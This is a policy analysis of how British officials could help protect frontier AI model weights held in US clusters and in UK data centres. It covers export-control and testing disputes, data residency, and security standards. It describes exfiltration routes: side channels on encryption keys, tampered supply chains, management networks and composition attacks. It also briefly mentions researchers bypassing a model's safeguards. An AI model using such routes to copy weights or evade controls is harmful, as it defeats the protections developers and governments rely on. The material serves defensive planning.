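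A company should therefore spend first on measures it can apply to every office: blocks on personal cloud accounts, checks on whether staff have outside businesses, a full search of someone's past activity after a suspicious transfer, and prompt action when people leave. These would cost more than refitting one floor in London, but they wouldn't leave other offices easier for a spy to target. London-only spending makes most sense for the rooms where London teams discuss work that the rest of the company has not yet seen.

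## Securing the US clusters and the reach of British authority

A spy who finds the researchers too hard to recruit can target the machines instead. Protecting those is up to the developer, the firms that own the chips and the building, and the American government. British officials can ask them for better security, and sometimes pay for it, but can't require it.

### Ways into a cluster

Guards and fences keep strangers out of a cluster, but technicians must regularly open the machines to repair them. The Abilene site will have about 400,000 chips when all eight buildings are running. If one chip in 50 needs a repair each year, technicians will handle about 22 a day. The memory on an AI chip loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a stolen chip is nearly useless to someone who wants the model. A stolen disk may hold a whole checkpoint, which gives the thief the model's weights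 if the company didn't encrypt it. Managers can send technicians in pairs and destroy failed disks on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer.

Somebody inside the building can also attempt a side-channel attack. Chips give off faint electromagnetic signals and draw slightly different amounts of power depending on what they are calculating, and an attacker can measure both and work backwards to a secret. A two-terabyte model is probably too big to recover this way, but the key that encrypts it may be only 32 bytes long. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich drew on 21 experts for the IAPS think tank report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* and judged that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. Independent researchers can't easily check this because the manufacturers keep the designs secret.

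A foreign intelligence service may not need to enter the building if it can tamper with equipment before delivery. A cable, a cooling system or a power unit could hide a way into the network. Data centres still depend on some components from China, and IAPS recommends that governments identify these and move production to more trusted places.

Management networks are easy to overlook. A large server usually contains a small second computer that lets an operator restart the server remotely, even when the main system has crashed. These second computers have their own network. Stolen weights could leave through it, and an egress limit that covers only the main network would not slow them.

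Companies can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip can't multiply encrypted numbers at a useful speed. The chip has to decrypt the weights first, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to copy them. Confidential computing hardware is designed to prevent this by keeping the decrypted weights in memory that the machine's administrator can't read. This would help most where a competitor owns the chips, as at the two Colossus sites.

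The protection has gaps on current chips. According to *Security Architecture*, part of a draft standard for AI data centres, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB200s at Abilene, rely on the ordinary processor beside them to isolate their memory and check their code. Commercial suppliers also don't design against physical attacks, so the protection doesn't cover an attack by a technician with a probe.

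The same document describes composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to do a forbidden one. The researcher in King's Cross might have permission to print a few hundred numbers from inside a model to find a bug. A program that did this billions of times, printing different numbers each time, would print the whole model. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the AI chip protects its own memory and verifies the order of its tasks, which could help with both problems.

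The most drastic measure is to isolate the cluster from the internet. Engineers can still bring data in through a data diode, a connection that physically works in only one direction. One version is an optical fibre with a transmitter at the outside end and a receiver at the inside end, so no signal can travel back out.

Someone also has to notice an attack and respond to it. According to *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, the usual monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic in an AI cluster, and shutting anything down is costly because computing time is lost. At $2 per chip per hour, stopping 400,000 chips to investigate an alarm would cost $800,000 an hour. A manager who has had three false alarms that month might well wait for more evidence before shutting down.

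### The five security levels

Specialists usually describe these defences with a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, an American research organisation. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains that they identified 38 ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. They then defined five levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

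| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or aren't targeting this company in particular |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The step from SL4 to SL5 is the one that matters if a foreign intelligence service decides a particular model is worth years of work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) claims only that SL5 defences "could plausibly" stop such an operation.

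A security level covers everything that protects the weights, including staff and suppliers. A heavily guarded cluster would fall short of SL3 if one bribed engineer could copy the weights. Securing the London office might therefore be necessary to reach a given level, but it could not be enough on its own.

The 2024 scale came with only preliminary benchmarks, so other groups have been turning it into specifications builders could follow. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft standard, has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. At a July 2026 workshop, the American standards body NIST heard presentations on this standard, on a separate RAND standard for SL3 and on a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards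 and Innovation, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026).

NIST's own work is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with traditional supercomputers to find threats that existing rules miss. NIST published it as a draft and took comments until 25 September 2026. A British official who wants to require the official standard at an American site would probably not find a finished one yet.

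### What has to be in the building plans

A company can add some controls to a running cluster in weeks, such as requiring a second person's approval or lowering the egress limit. It can't easily build a shielded wall around a hall full of working machines or install a physically separate network under the floor. IAPS found that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and for some features it is the only option.

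The SL5 Task Force therefore started with facilities, hardware and workforce, which companies must plan years ahead. The June 2026 version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on these areas and contains 43 controls. The target date for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants companies to be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to run at it all the time. They could not switch that quickly if they still had to rebuild the data halls or replace the chips.

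The chips may be the hardest part. The task force's *Open Questions* include whether suitable ones will be available in time. The task force also doesn't know whether anyone can adequately secure the fast links between distant sites. If nobody can, staff would have to carry the data between sites on disks, which could rule out training one model in several places.

Driving from Microsoft's Wisconsin site to its Atlanta site takes about 12 hours. If the two sites could exchange their adjustments only by road, twice a day, they would do so about 180 times in a three-month training run. They may normally need many thousands of exchanges. A company could try to redesign training to need fewer, or put the whole cluster in one place and find the electricity for it there.

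The systems that answer users' requests look easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that only run finished models, with strict partitions between parts of the system, data diodes, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. RAND says these sites could be built today with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response.

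That is of limited help to the London offices. A site of this kind protects only the copies it runs, and researchers' copies would remain on ordinary research clusters because researchers need to change models and look inside them.

### Where the companies stand

In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that a few had perhaps begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She explained in a talk that this was her informal judgement from working with the companies (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). The estimate is a year and a half old, and she has a professional interest in persuading companies to do more.

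Thiergart also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected companies to cut back on this. If any laptop in King's Cross still holds weights, locking it away at night would protect them directly. An assessor should ask about this before assuming that all the weights are in America.

Anthropic's account is broadly consistent with her estimate. However, RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 have misleadingly similar names. SL3 covers sophisticated insiders, whom ASL-3 leaves out, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. IAPS concluded more generally that new AI data centres are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

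None of these assessments gives a level for a particular site. A developer could be near SL3 in a building it helped to design and well below it in one it rents from a competitor.

### What Britain can do about a site in Texas

British officials have five main ways to influence security at an American cluster.

| Route | Who decides | What it covers | Could it include commercial weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
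| A visit by British officials | The developer and the site's owners; also the US Department of Defense if the visitors need to see its classified material | Whatever the hosts agree to show | Yes, if they agree |
| F1686 approval | The Ministry of Defence's project team | Classified work on one defence programme | Only a copy that the project makes classified |
| Confirmation of a site's clearance | The American security authority | Whether the site may hold classified material | No |
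| A condition in a government contract | The department and the company | Whatever they write into it | Yes |
| Voluntary evidence | The company and its cloud partners | Whatever they choose to provide | Yes |

#### Visits

A British inspector has no right to enter an American data centre. She can visit a site that does only commercial work if the hosts invite her. If she needs to see classified material, the Ministry of Defence sends her request through the British Embassy in Washington. The request must reach the ministry's visits office at least 35 working days before the visit, except in an emergency. In addition, either she must have a contact at the US Department of Defense, or the American company must have an export licence or a similar approval.

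A company with seven weeks' notice can tidy up its site, but the visit would still reveal things it can't easily change in that time, such as whether the management network is physically separate and whether technicians work alone.

#### Subcontracting classified work

Defence suppliers use the F1686 procedure to ask permission to pass classified work on a Ministry of Defence programme to another company. Suppose the British subsidiary with the sonar contract has no cluster, so it wants to train its model on chips that its American parent rents in Texas. Although the parent owns the supplier, it counts as a third party because it has no contract with the ministry for this programme.

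The steps would be roughly as follows:

1. The subsidiary consults the ministry's project team before it starts discussions with its parent.
2. It applies for approval, which an overseas subcontract needs if any of the work is OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. Work inside Britain needs it only at SECRET or above, and then only if the subcontractor's site isn't already cleared.
3. Because the recordings are SECRET, the team can approve the transfer only if the Texas site already has a facility clearance of its own.
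4. The Industry Security Assurance Centre supplies the security terms for the subcontract and arranges for the American authority to oversee the work.
5. When the work ends, the parent returns the classified material unless the ministry agrees otherwise.

If another firm owns the chips in Texas, that firm may count as a further subcontractor and need its own approval. The contract terms replace the Official Secrets Act and the National Security Act, which the Ministry of Defence considers inappropriate for an overseas supplier. F1686 approval is not an export licence, so the subsidiary might also need a licence before sending the recordings.

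This is the strongest formal link between British security rules and an American cluster, but it covers only the programme's classified material, and even there the British side relies on American officials for oversight.

#### Confirming a clearance

The Industry Security Assurance Centre can also ask the American authority whether a particular site has clearance. A "yes" would show that the American government trusts part of the site with classified material, but not that the commercial weights are in that part or that the same guards and network rules protect them. A "no" wouldn't show that the weights are poorly protected, since a purely commercial site has no reason to seek clearance.

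#### Contracts and voluntary evidence

A government department that buys an AI service can negotiate conditions that F1686 doesn't offer. The department could require the company to report any theft of the model's weights, let an independent assessor test the egress limits, or run the department's service only from sites that meet SL3. These conditions could cover ordinary commercial weights, because the department would be using the same model as other customers.

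If the contract protects only the copies of the model that answer the department's questions, a thief can steal a different copy. A condition covering every copy would be far more useful, but the company would have to persuade each cloud partner to accept it, and might prefer to lose the contract. A finished standard would help, because the department could then ask for something that other customers were also asking for.

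Without a contract, officials depend on what the company volunteers. This could be a lot, because the company wants to be trusted and might have had its clusters tested for its own purposes. The best evidence would be an outside tester's report that names the sites, the level each was tested against and the failures. The company can still leave out its worst site, so officials should compare the report with the inventory of copies.

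### The June 2026 export-control directive

The American government has much more direct power. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted cyber defenders. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter that made it stop foreigners from using either model.

The letter reached Anthropic on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, or 10:21 p.m. in London. Lutnick required a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply.

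This was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for something. Lutnick cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The head of the bureau that runs export controls later told Congress that there had been no review by other departments and none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

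Officials were worried about a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. But it obeyed the order, which covered its foreign employees as well as its customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

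The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change his mind. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

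#### What happened in London

There seems to be no public account of how the order affected Anthropic's London office. On paper, a British researcher there needed a licence to use Mythos 5 for the first 14 days and Fable 5 for all 18. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Oddly, because of the order's wording, in the last four days she could legally use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

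American staff in London may have had the same problem. Anthropic described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, but Lutnick's wording also covered anyone outside the United States, regardless of nationality. A British official could ask how the company treated its American staff in London, whether anyone there got a licence, and whether the researchers could still work on the underlying weights under another name, since the public documents don't show any of this.

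The episode does show that the US government can cut off a London office without taking any action at the site. The licence requirement would have been the same even if the ministry had cleared every floor and vetted every researcher. The wording that Bloomberg published made no exception for allied countries or for sites that an allied government had approved. A similar letter to Google could affect many more people, since DeepMind has about ten times as many staff in Britain as Anthropic had in April.

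#### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department's legal position was uncertain. It had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

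These arguments help customers more than they help a London researcher who can read the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question never sees the model's weights or code, so the company has probably not "released" the technology to that user. It makes an exception for Anthropic employees who work with the weights directly. A court could therefore reject the department's restrictions on customers and still let it restrict the staff whose access matters most for theft.

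### The hold on British testers

The AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and leading companies had voluntarily given it early access to other models. In September, the White House limited this access by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report.

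An American official said that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

The hold ended within about three weeks of becoming public. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and the British government confirmed the next day that early testing would continue. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. When a reporter asked whether it would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of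 any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

The institute's location in London made no difference, because its access depended on the companies' consent and they were unwilling to defy their own government to maintain that access.

### Whether cooperation is enough

Someone who favours working with Washington could reasonably reply that Britain doesn't need jurisdiction. Both governments want to keep frontier weights away from China and Russia. American officials can enter American sites, and British defence programmes already rely on them to oversee secret work there. If Britain persuaded NIST to adopt a demanding standard, that could improve security at every cluster in the table of sites, whereas accrediting a London office would not improve it at any of them. Narayan's success in October also shows that a British minister can change an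 American decision.

This argument is strong when applied to theft. American officials have their own reasons to protect the weights, so Britain would mostly be pushing them to do more of what they already want. British agencies could contribute intelligence about attackers, and the AI Security Institute could share what it learns from testing models that may be used for hacking. Britain would have to accept that it couldn't check the results independently.

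Cooperation is less dependable if Britain's aim is to keep using the models, because the two governments' interests can diverge. An American official who fears a security flaw may see foreign access as part of the problem. Both the June order and the September request were made with little regard for British plans. Britain regained access each time, but a hospital or cyber defence team that relied on a model could not have waited three weeks for diplomats to restore it.

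Britain could try to reduce that risk by agreeing exceptions with Washington in advance. Lutnick's second letter offers a precedent, because it exempted named organisations and their foreign staff. Washington might agree to let researchers at a London office keep their access during a future restriction in return for inspections of the office. The inspections would have to cover much more than doors and alarms, because American officials would presumably want to know what the people inside could do with the weights.

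## Protecting copies of the weights held in Britain

British inspectors can do much more to protect a copy of the weights in London than one in Indiana, and there are almost certainly copies in London. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers to run several Claude models entirely within its London data centres, which requires loading the weights there.

### What "UK data residency" covers

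Cloud companies use this phrase for different promises, and some of them have nothing to do with weights.

| Promise | What is in Britain | Is there a local copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data is stored in the UK | Documents and chat histories | Not necessarily |
| Requests are processed in the UK | The chips that calculate the answers | Yes, a complete copy in the chips' memory |
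| The weights are stored in the UK | The weight file, perhaps as a backup | Yes, even if nobody runs it there |

Suppose a London hospital wants a model to summarise patients' letters. The cloud company can store the letters in Slough, send the text to a model in Iowa, and save the summaries in Slough. The company has then kept its promise to store the data in Britain, even though the weights never left Iowa.

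Google Cloud makes the same distinction in its documentation, between data "at rest" and "ML processing". The British option in its *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions*, which covers a product for businesses, is a commitment about data at rest, so it is not evidence that Gemini weights are held in Britain.

Stored data can occasionally include weights, because a customer who has adapted a model may keep the result in a British data centre. An assessor should ask whether the customer stores a whole model or only a small file of adjustments, which is useless without the original model.

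### Which models run in Britain

AWS can process a customer's request in the region the customer chose, somewhere in a wider area such as Europe, or anywhere in the world. The table shows which of these options it offers customers in London, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*.

| Model | Can AWS process requests wholly in London? | Other routes from London |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 | Yes | Europe or worldwide |
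| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Europe or worldwide |
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | No | Europe or worldwide |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | No | Worldwide only |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) | No | Worldwide only |

A "yes" is strong evidence of a serving copy in London, but a "no" is weaker evidence against one, because requests sent by the wider routes can also be served in London. Under the European route described in AWS's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a request from London may stay there or go to Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Spain, Ireland or Paris. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives worldwide routing as the only option from London and doesn't list the participating regions. There could be a London copy of Fable 5.1, but nothing in the table suggests one.

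Customers' rules about where their data is processed help to bring weights to Britain. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a repost of an AWS article from August, describes a US-based organisation that wanted its engineers to use Claude for programming. Its compliance team insisted that AWS process every request in London, and would not accept a service that took requests in London but could process them elsewhere. At the time, only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 qualified. AWS's table now includes two newer models, so a rule meant to keep customers' data in one place can lead to weights being held in more places.

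According to the article, a customer can use AWS's logs to check which region handled each request. A search of the London log should find every request, and the same search in other regions should find none. An assessor could ask a British customer for these logs without involving Anthropic. The logs would show the region but not the building, and only AWS can say which building it was.

Google has made narrower promises. Costello, who runs Google Cloud's business in Britain, announced in *From AI potential to agentic reality* (2026) that Google would offer processing inside the UK for Gemini 3.5 Flash by late June 2026. Google's *Data residency for machine learning processing* had earlier offered the same for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Flash models are smaller and cheaper than Google's largest, so neither promise shows that a copy of its best model is held in the UK. Google Cloud lists processing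 locations for each model, with a column for the UK, and an assessor should check the entry for Gemini 4 Argon. Its table for Claude has no UK column, so Google makes no commitment to run Claude in the UK.

GPT is the least clear case. AWS's table shows no London copy of GPT-5.6, but Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models and has data centres in Britain. OpenAI or Microsoft would have to confirm whether any of those data centres holds a current model.

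A serving copy of the weights in an AWS building may be only a few miles from Anthropic's London office, but accrediting the office would not protect it. AWS controls the doors and the machines, and a researcher in that office may have no more access to the nearby copy than to one in Indiana. A British official who wants to inspect the copy's physical security needs to talk to AWS.

### Air-gapped government installations

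British accreditation could protect weights most directly in an air-gapped installation. If the subsidiary with the sonar contract brought a copy of the model to its cleared floor instead of sending the navy's recordings to Texas, the guards, alarms and vetting that protect the recordings would also protect the weights.

The office itself may be unsuitable, because even one rack of AI chips needs far more power and cooling than an ordinary room provides. A cleared room in a commercial data centre would be more practical, though the site would need its own clearance. If the machines were in a government building, the department's own security rules would apply, because facility security clearance is for suppliers' premises.

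An air gap stops anyone from logging in remotely or sending the weights to an outside server, so a thief has to get into the room or recruit someone who works there. The rules on portable drives therefore matter most. Staff should record every drive that enters and have two people present when anyone connects new storage.

In return, the developer gives up the ability to watch the logs, close an account or withdraw the model, and it has to trust the customer's staff with a complete copy. Confidential computing would help only partly, because a government that hosts the machine has physical access to it, which current hardware doesn't defend against.

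#### The Ministry of Defence and Google

In September 2025, the Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million agreement with Google Cloud for a "sovereign" cloud, meaning one that keeps the ministry's data under British control. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run Gemini, so the agreement could bring Gemini's weights onto British defence premises. There seems to be no public confirmation that it has, and the cloud's storage, databases and ordinary software would be useful to the ministry without Gemini.

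An official with access to the contract could quickly find out whether the order includes Gemini, which version, whose building the machines are in and who can remove a disk. If the order does include Gemini, this may be the clearest case of British security rules directly protecting a copy of an American company's weights.

#### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

The United States has already done something similar. OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put o1, or another of its o-series reasoning models, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By 28 August 2025, Venado was on the classified network and running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

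The laboratory installed the model on its own computer, so its scientists don't send their questions to OpenAI's data centres. A computer on a classified network can't download the weights directly from OpenAI. Unless OpenAI loaded them before the computer was moved to that network, somebody presumably carried them in on a disk or sent them through a controlled one-way link. The weights need as much protection in transit as they do once installed, so the company should encrypt the file, send the key separately and wipe any disk it used.

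Los Alamos is a favourable case because the developer, the laboratory and the security officials are all American. A British installation would leave a foreign government holding a complete copy of the weights, and the developer might need an American export licence to send it.

The copy of o3 on Venado, at a nuclear weapons laboratory, was probably among the best guarded. OpenAI was also serving o3 to ordinary customers from commercial data centres at the time, so a thief who wanted the model had no reason to start with the laboratory's copy.

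### The arithmetic of many copies

Suppose there are *n* copies of a model and each has a probability *p* of being stolen in a given year. The chance that a thief gets at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This assumes that every copy is complete, equally useful and equally well protected, and that a theft at one site doesn't change the odds of a theft at another. The table's 2% value for *p* is invented.

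| Number of copies | Chance of losing at least one | The same, if one copy becomes impossible to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| 20 | 33% | 32% |
| 50 | 64% | 63% |

With 20 copies, perfect security in London would reduce the overall risk of theft by about one percentage point. Halving the risk at each of the 20 sites would reduce the overall risk to 18%. Deleting the London copy would help as much as protecting it perfectly, and would cost much less if nobody needed it.

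Real sites differ, and a thief who can compare them will go to the weakest. The sites may also share a flaw, since they often run the same software. If one flaw opens all 20 sites, the thief needs only that flaw, and better locks in London won't prevent the theft.

The same arithmetic can favour spending on London if the copy there is much easier to steal than the others. Suppose 19 copies each have a 1% chance of theft and the London copy has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is then 34%, and bringing London up to the standard of the others cuts it to 18%. An assessor therefore needs to know how the British copy compares with the rest before recommending spending on it. This comparison is difficult from outside, because AWS and Anthropic don't publish their relevant test results by site.

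### When a British copy is worth protecting

Bringing a British copy up to the general standard is worthwhile even if nobody can prove that it falls short. A company that protects its American sites well wastes much of that effort if it neglects a small foreign one. Going far beyond the general standard makes sense mainly when the copy is special.

A model trained further on secret sonar recordings is special because no other copy contains what it learned from them. An unreleased model that a company lends to British testers may also be special if only a few other copies exist. The London copy of Opus 5.5 is valuable but not special in either way, because the same weights are available in several other places.

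Protection also prevents harms other than theft. Someone who can alter a copy that serves British customers could make the model write insecure code or give subtly wrong answers. Copies elsewhere would not protect those customers, though comparing the files would help the company spot the change. Securing the machines also helps protect customers' questions, which pass through them and may contain secrets.

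Prosecution is also easier when the weights are held in Britain. If a spy working for a foreign power copies them from a machine in London, at least part of the conduct takes place in the UK, so prosecutors can avoid much of the argument about jurisdiction that a theft in Texas would raise under section 2 of the National Security Act.

A local copy gives Britain only limited independence. During the June 2026 export controls, Anthropic switched off two models for everyone. A serving copy in London would not have prevented this, because the company and its cloud partner decide whether such a copy runs. An air-gapped copy might have kept working, as nobody could have switched it off remotely, but its users could still have faced legal restrictions and it would have received no updates.

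### Rules for British data centres

The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gives operators closer contact with officials and more help in an emergency, such as a major cyber attack. It does not by itself require an operator to install a fence or an egress limit.

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require larger cloud companies to manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents. The regulations are mainly about keeping services running, so a company might not have to report the theft of a model worth billions if the thief copied it without interrupting the service.

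The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, extends this regime to data centres themselves. As introduced, it applied to sites with at least 1 megawatt of capacity, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. It required a first report within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. The bill left much of the detail to later regulations, so an assessor should check which duties are in force before relying on them.

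These rules cover the resilience of infrastructure. They do not set a standard for guarding model weights, and complying with them would not show that a site could stop a foreign intelligence service.

### Why the largest clusters have not come

Britain has serving copies but no known cluster on the scale of Abilene. The best-known attempt to bring OpenAI's models to Britain was Stargate UK, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 with the chip maker Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale. They planned to start with about 8,000 chips in north-east England and perhaps expand to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

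Even the larger number is about 8% of the roughly 400,000 chips planned for Abilene. The partners intended the site to run OpenAI's models for public services, regulated industries and national security customers. It would have brought copies of the weights to Britain, but not OpenAI's main training work.

OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation. The Next Web reports that industrial electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in America. At an assumed American price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site would pay about $53 million a year for electricity in America and $210 million in Britain. The site could power roughly 48,000 of the chips used at Abilene, which would rent for about $840 million a year at $2 an hour each. The higher electricity price would therefore add a little under a fifth to the rental cost. That is a serious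 increase, but it might not deter a customer who badly wanted a British site.

Delay may matter as much, because a developer can build a data centre in 18 to 24 months but may wait three to eight years for a grid connection. Chips bought for a data centre still waiting for power would be out of date before anyone could use them. Requests for connections rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, and data centres accounted for about 75 of the 125.

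The regulatory objection concerned copyright. The government had not decided when developers may train models on protected works, and OpenAI may have feared that a British data centre would expose it to stricter rules than it faces at home. That concern is a better reason to avoid training models in Britain than to avoid running finished ones there. OpenAI said it would go ahead when conditions improved but gave no date, and there seems to be no public sign that the project has restarted.

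Nscale had another setback in October 2026, when Microsoft withdrew from the site Nscale had planned at Loughton in Essex. Microsoft would have been the main tenant, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. The project was already late, apparently because of its grid connection. Since Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, Loughton might have held copies of them, though Microsoft could equally have used the chips for something else.

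Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London, in September 2025, as part of a two-year, £5 billion investment in Britain. Costello describes the site as supporting growing demand and does not mention training Gemini there. It is still an obvious building for an assessor to ask about, because Google could own the site, the chips and the model, and so could answer every question itself.

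### The American case against clusters abroad

Cheaper electricity would not remove American doubts about putting frontier clusters in other countries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from an American think tank, sets out four concerns:

- **Theft and sabotage.** A large site concentrates chips, unpublished software and weights in one place, which attracts foreign spies and insiders.
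- **Jurisdiction.** The host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates.
- **Dependency.** The host could use an expensive site as leverage in a dispute, because the United States would find it slow and costly to replace.
- **Physical attack.** Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, and agreements with a host country can't guarantee that this won't happen again.

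Some of these concerns apply only weakly to Britain. It is much further from Iranian drones than Bahrain is, and its intelligence services already share secrets with America's. Jurisdiction is a more realistic concern. Brookings points out that even close allies have laws that may conflict with American interests, and Britain's reported demand in 2025 for access to Apple customers' encrypted data caused this kind of dispute with Washington.

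Brookings argues that whether foreign hosting is acceptable should depend on the country, the operator and the work. It is most concerned about sites that develop new models, including those that run models for research. The case for hosting abroad is stronger for serving finished models, because users get faster answers from a nearby data centre. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google builds data centres overseas, but the paper's distinction between developing and serving models is still sensible.

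A serving copy of a released model contains the same weights as the copy in America, unless the company has compressed it, so each new country that holds one adds another place to steal them. Keeping development in America mainly protects unreleased models and the methods used to make them. American officials could accept more serving copies in London and still refuse to let a British site train the next model, even if it were better guarded.
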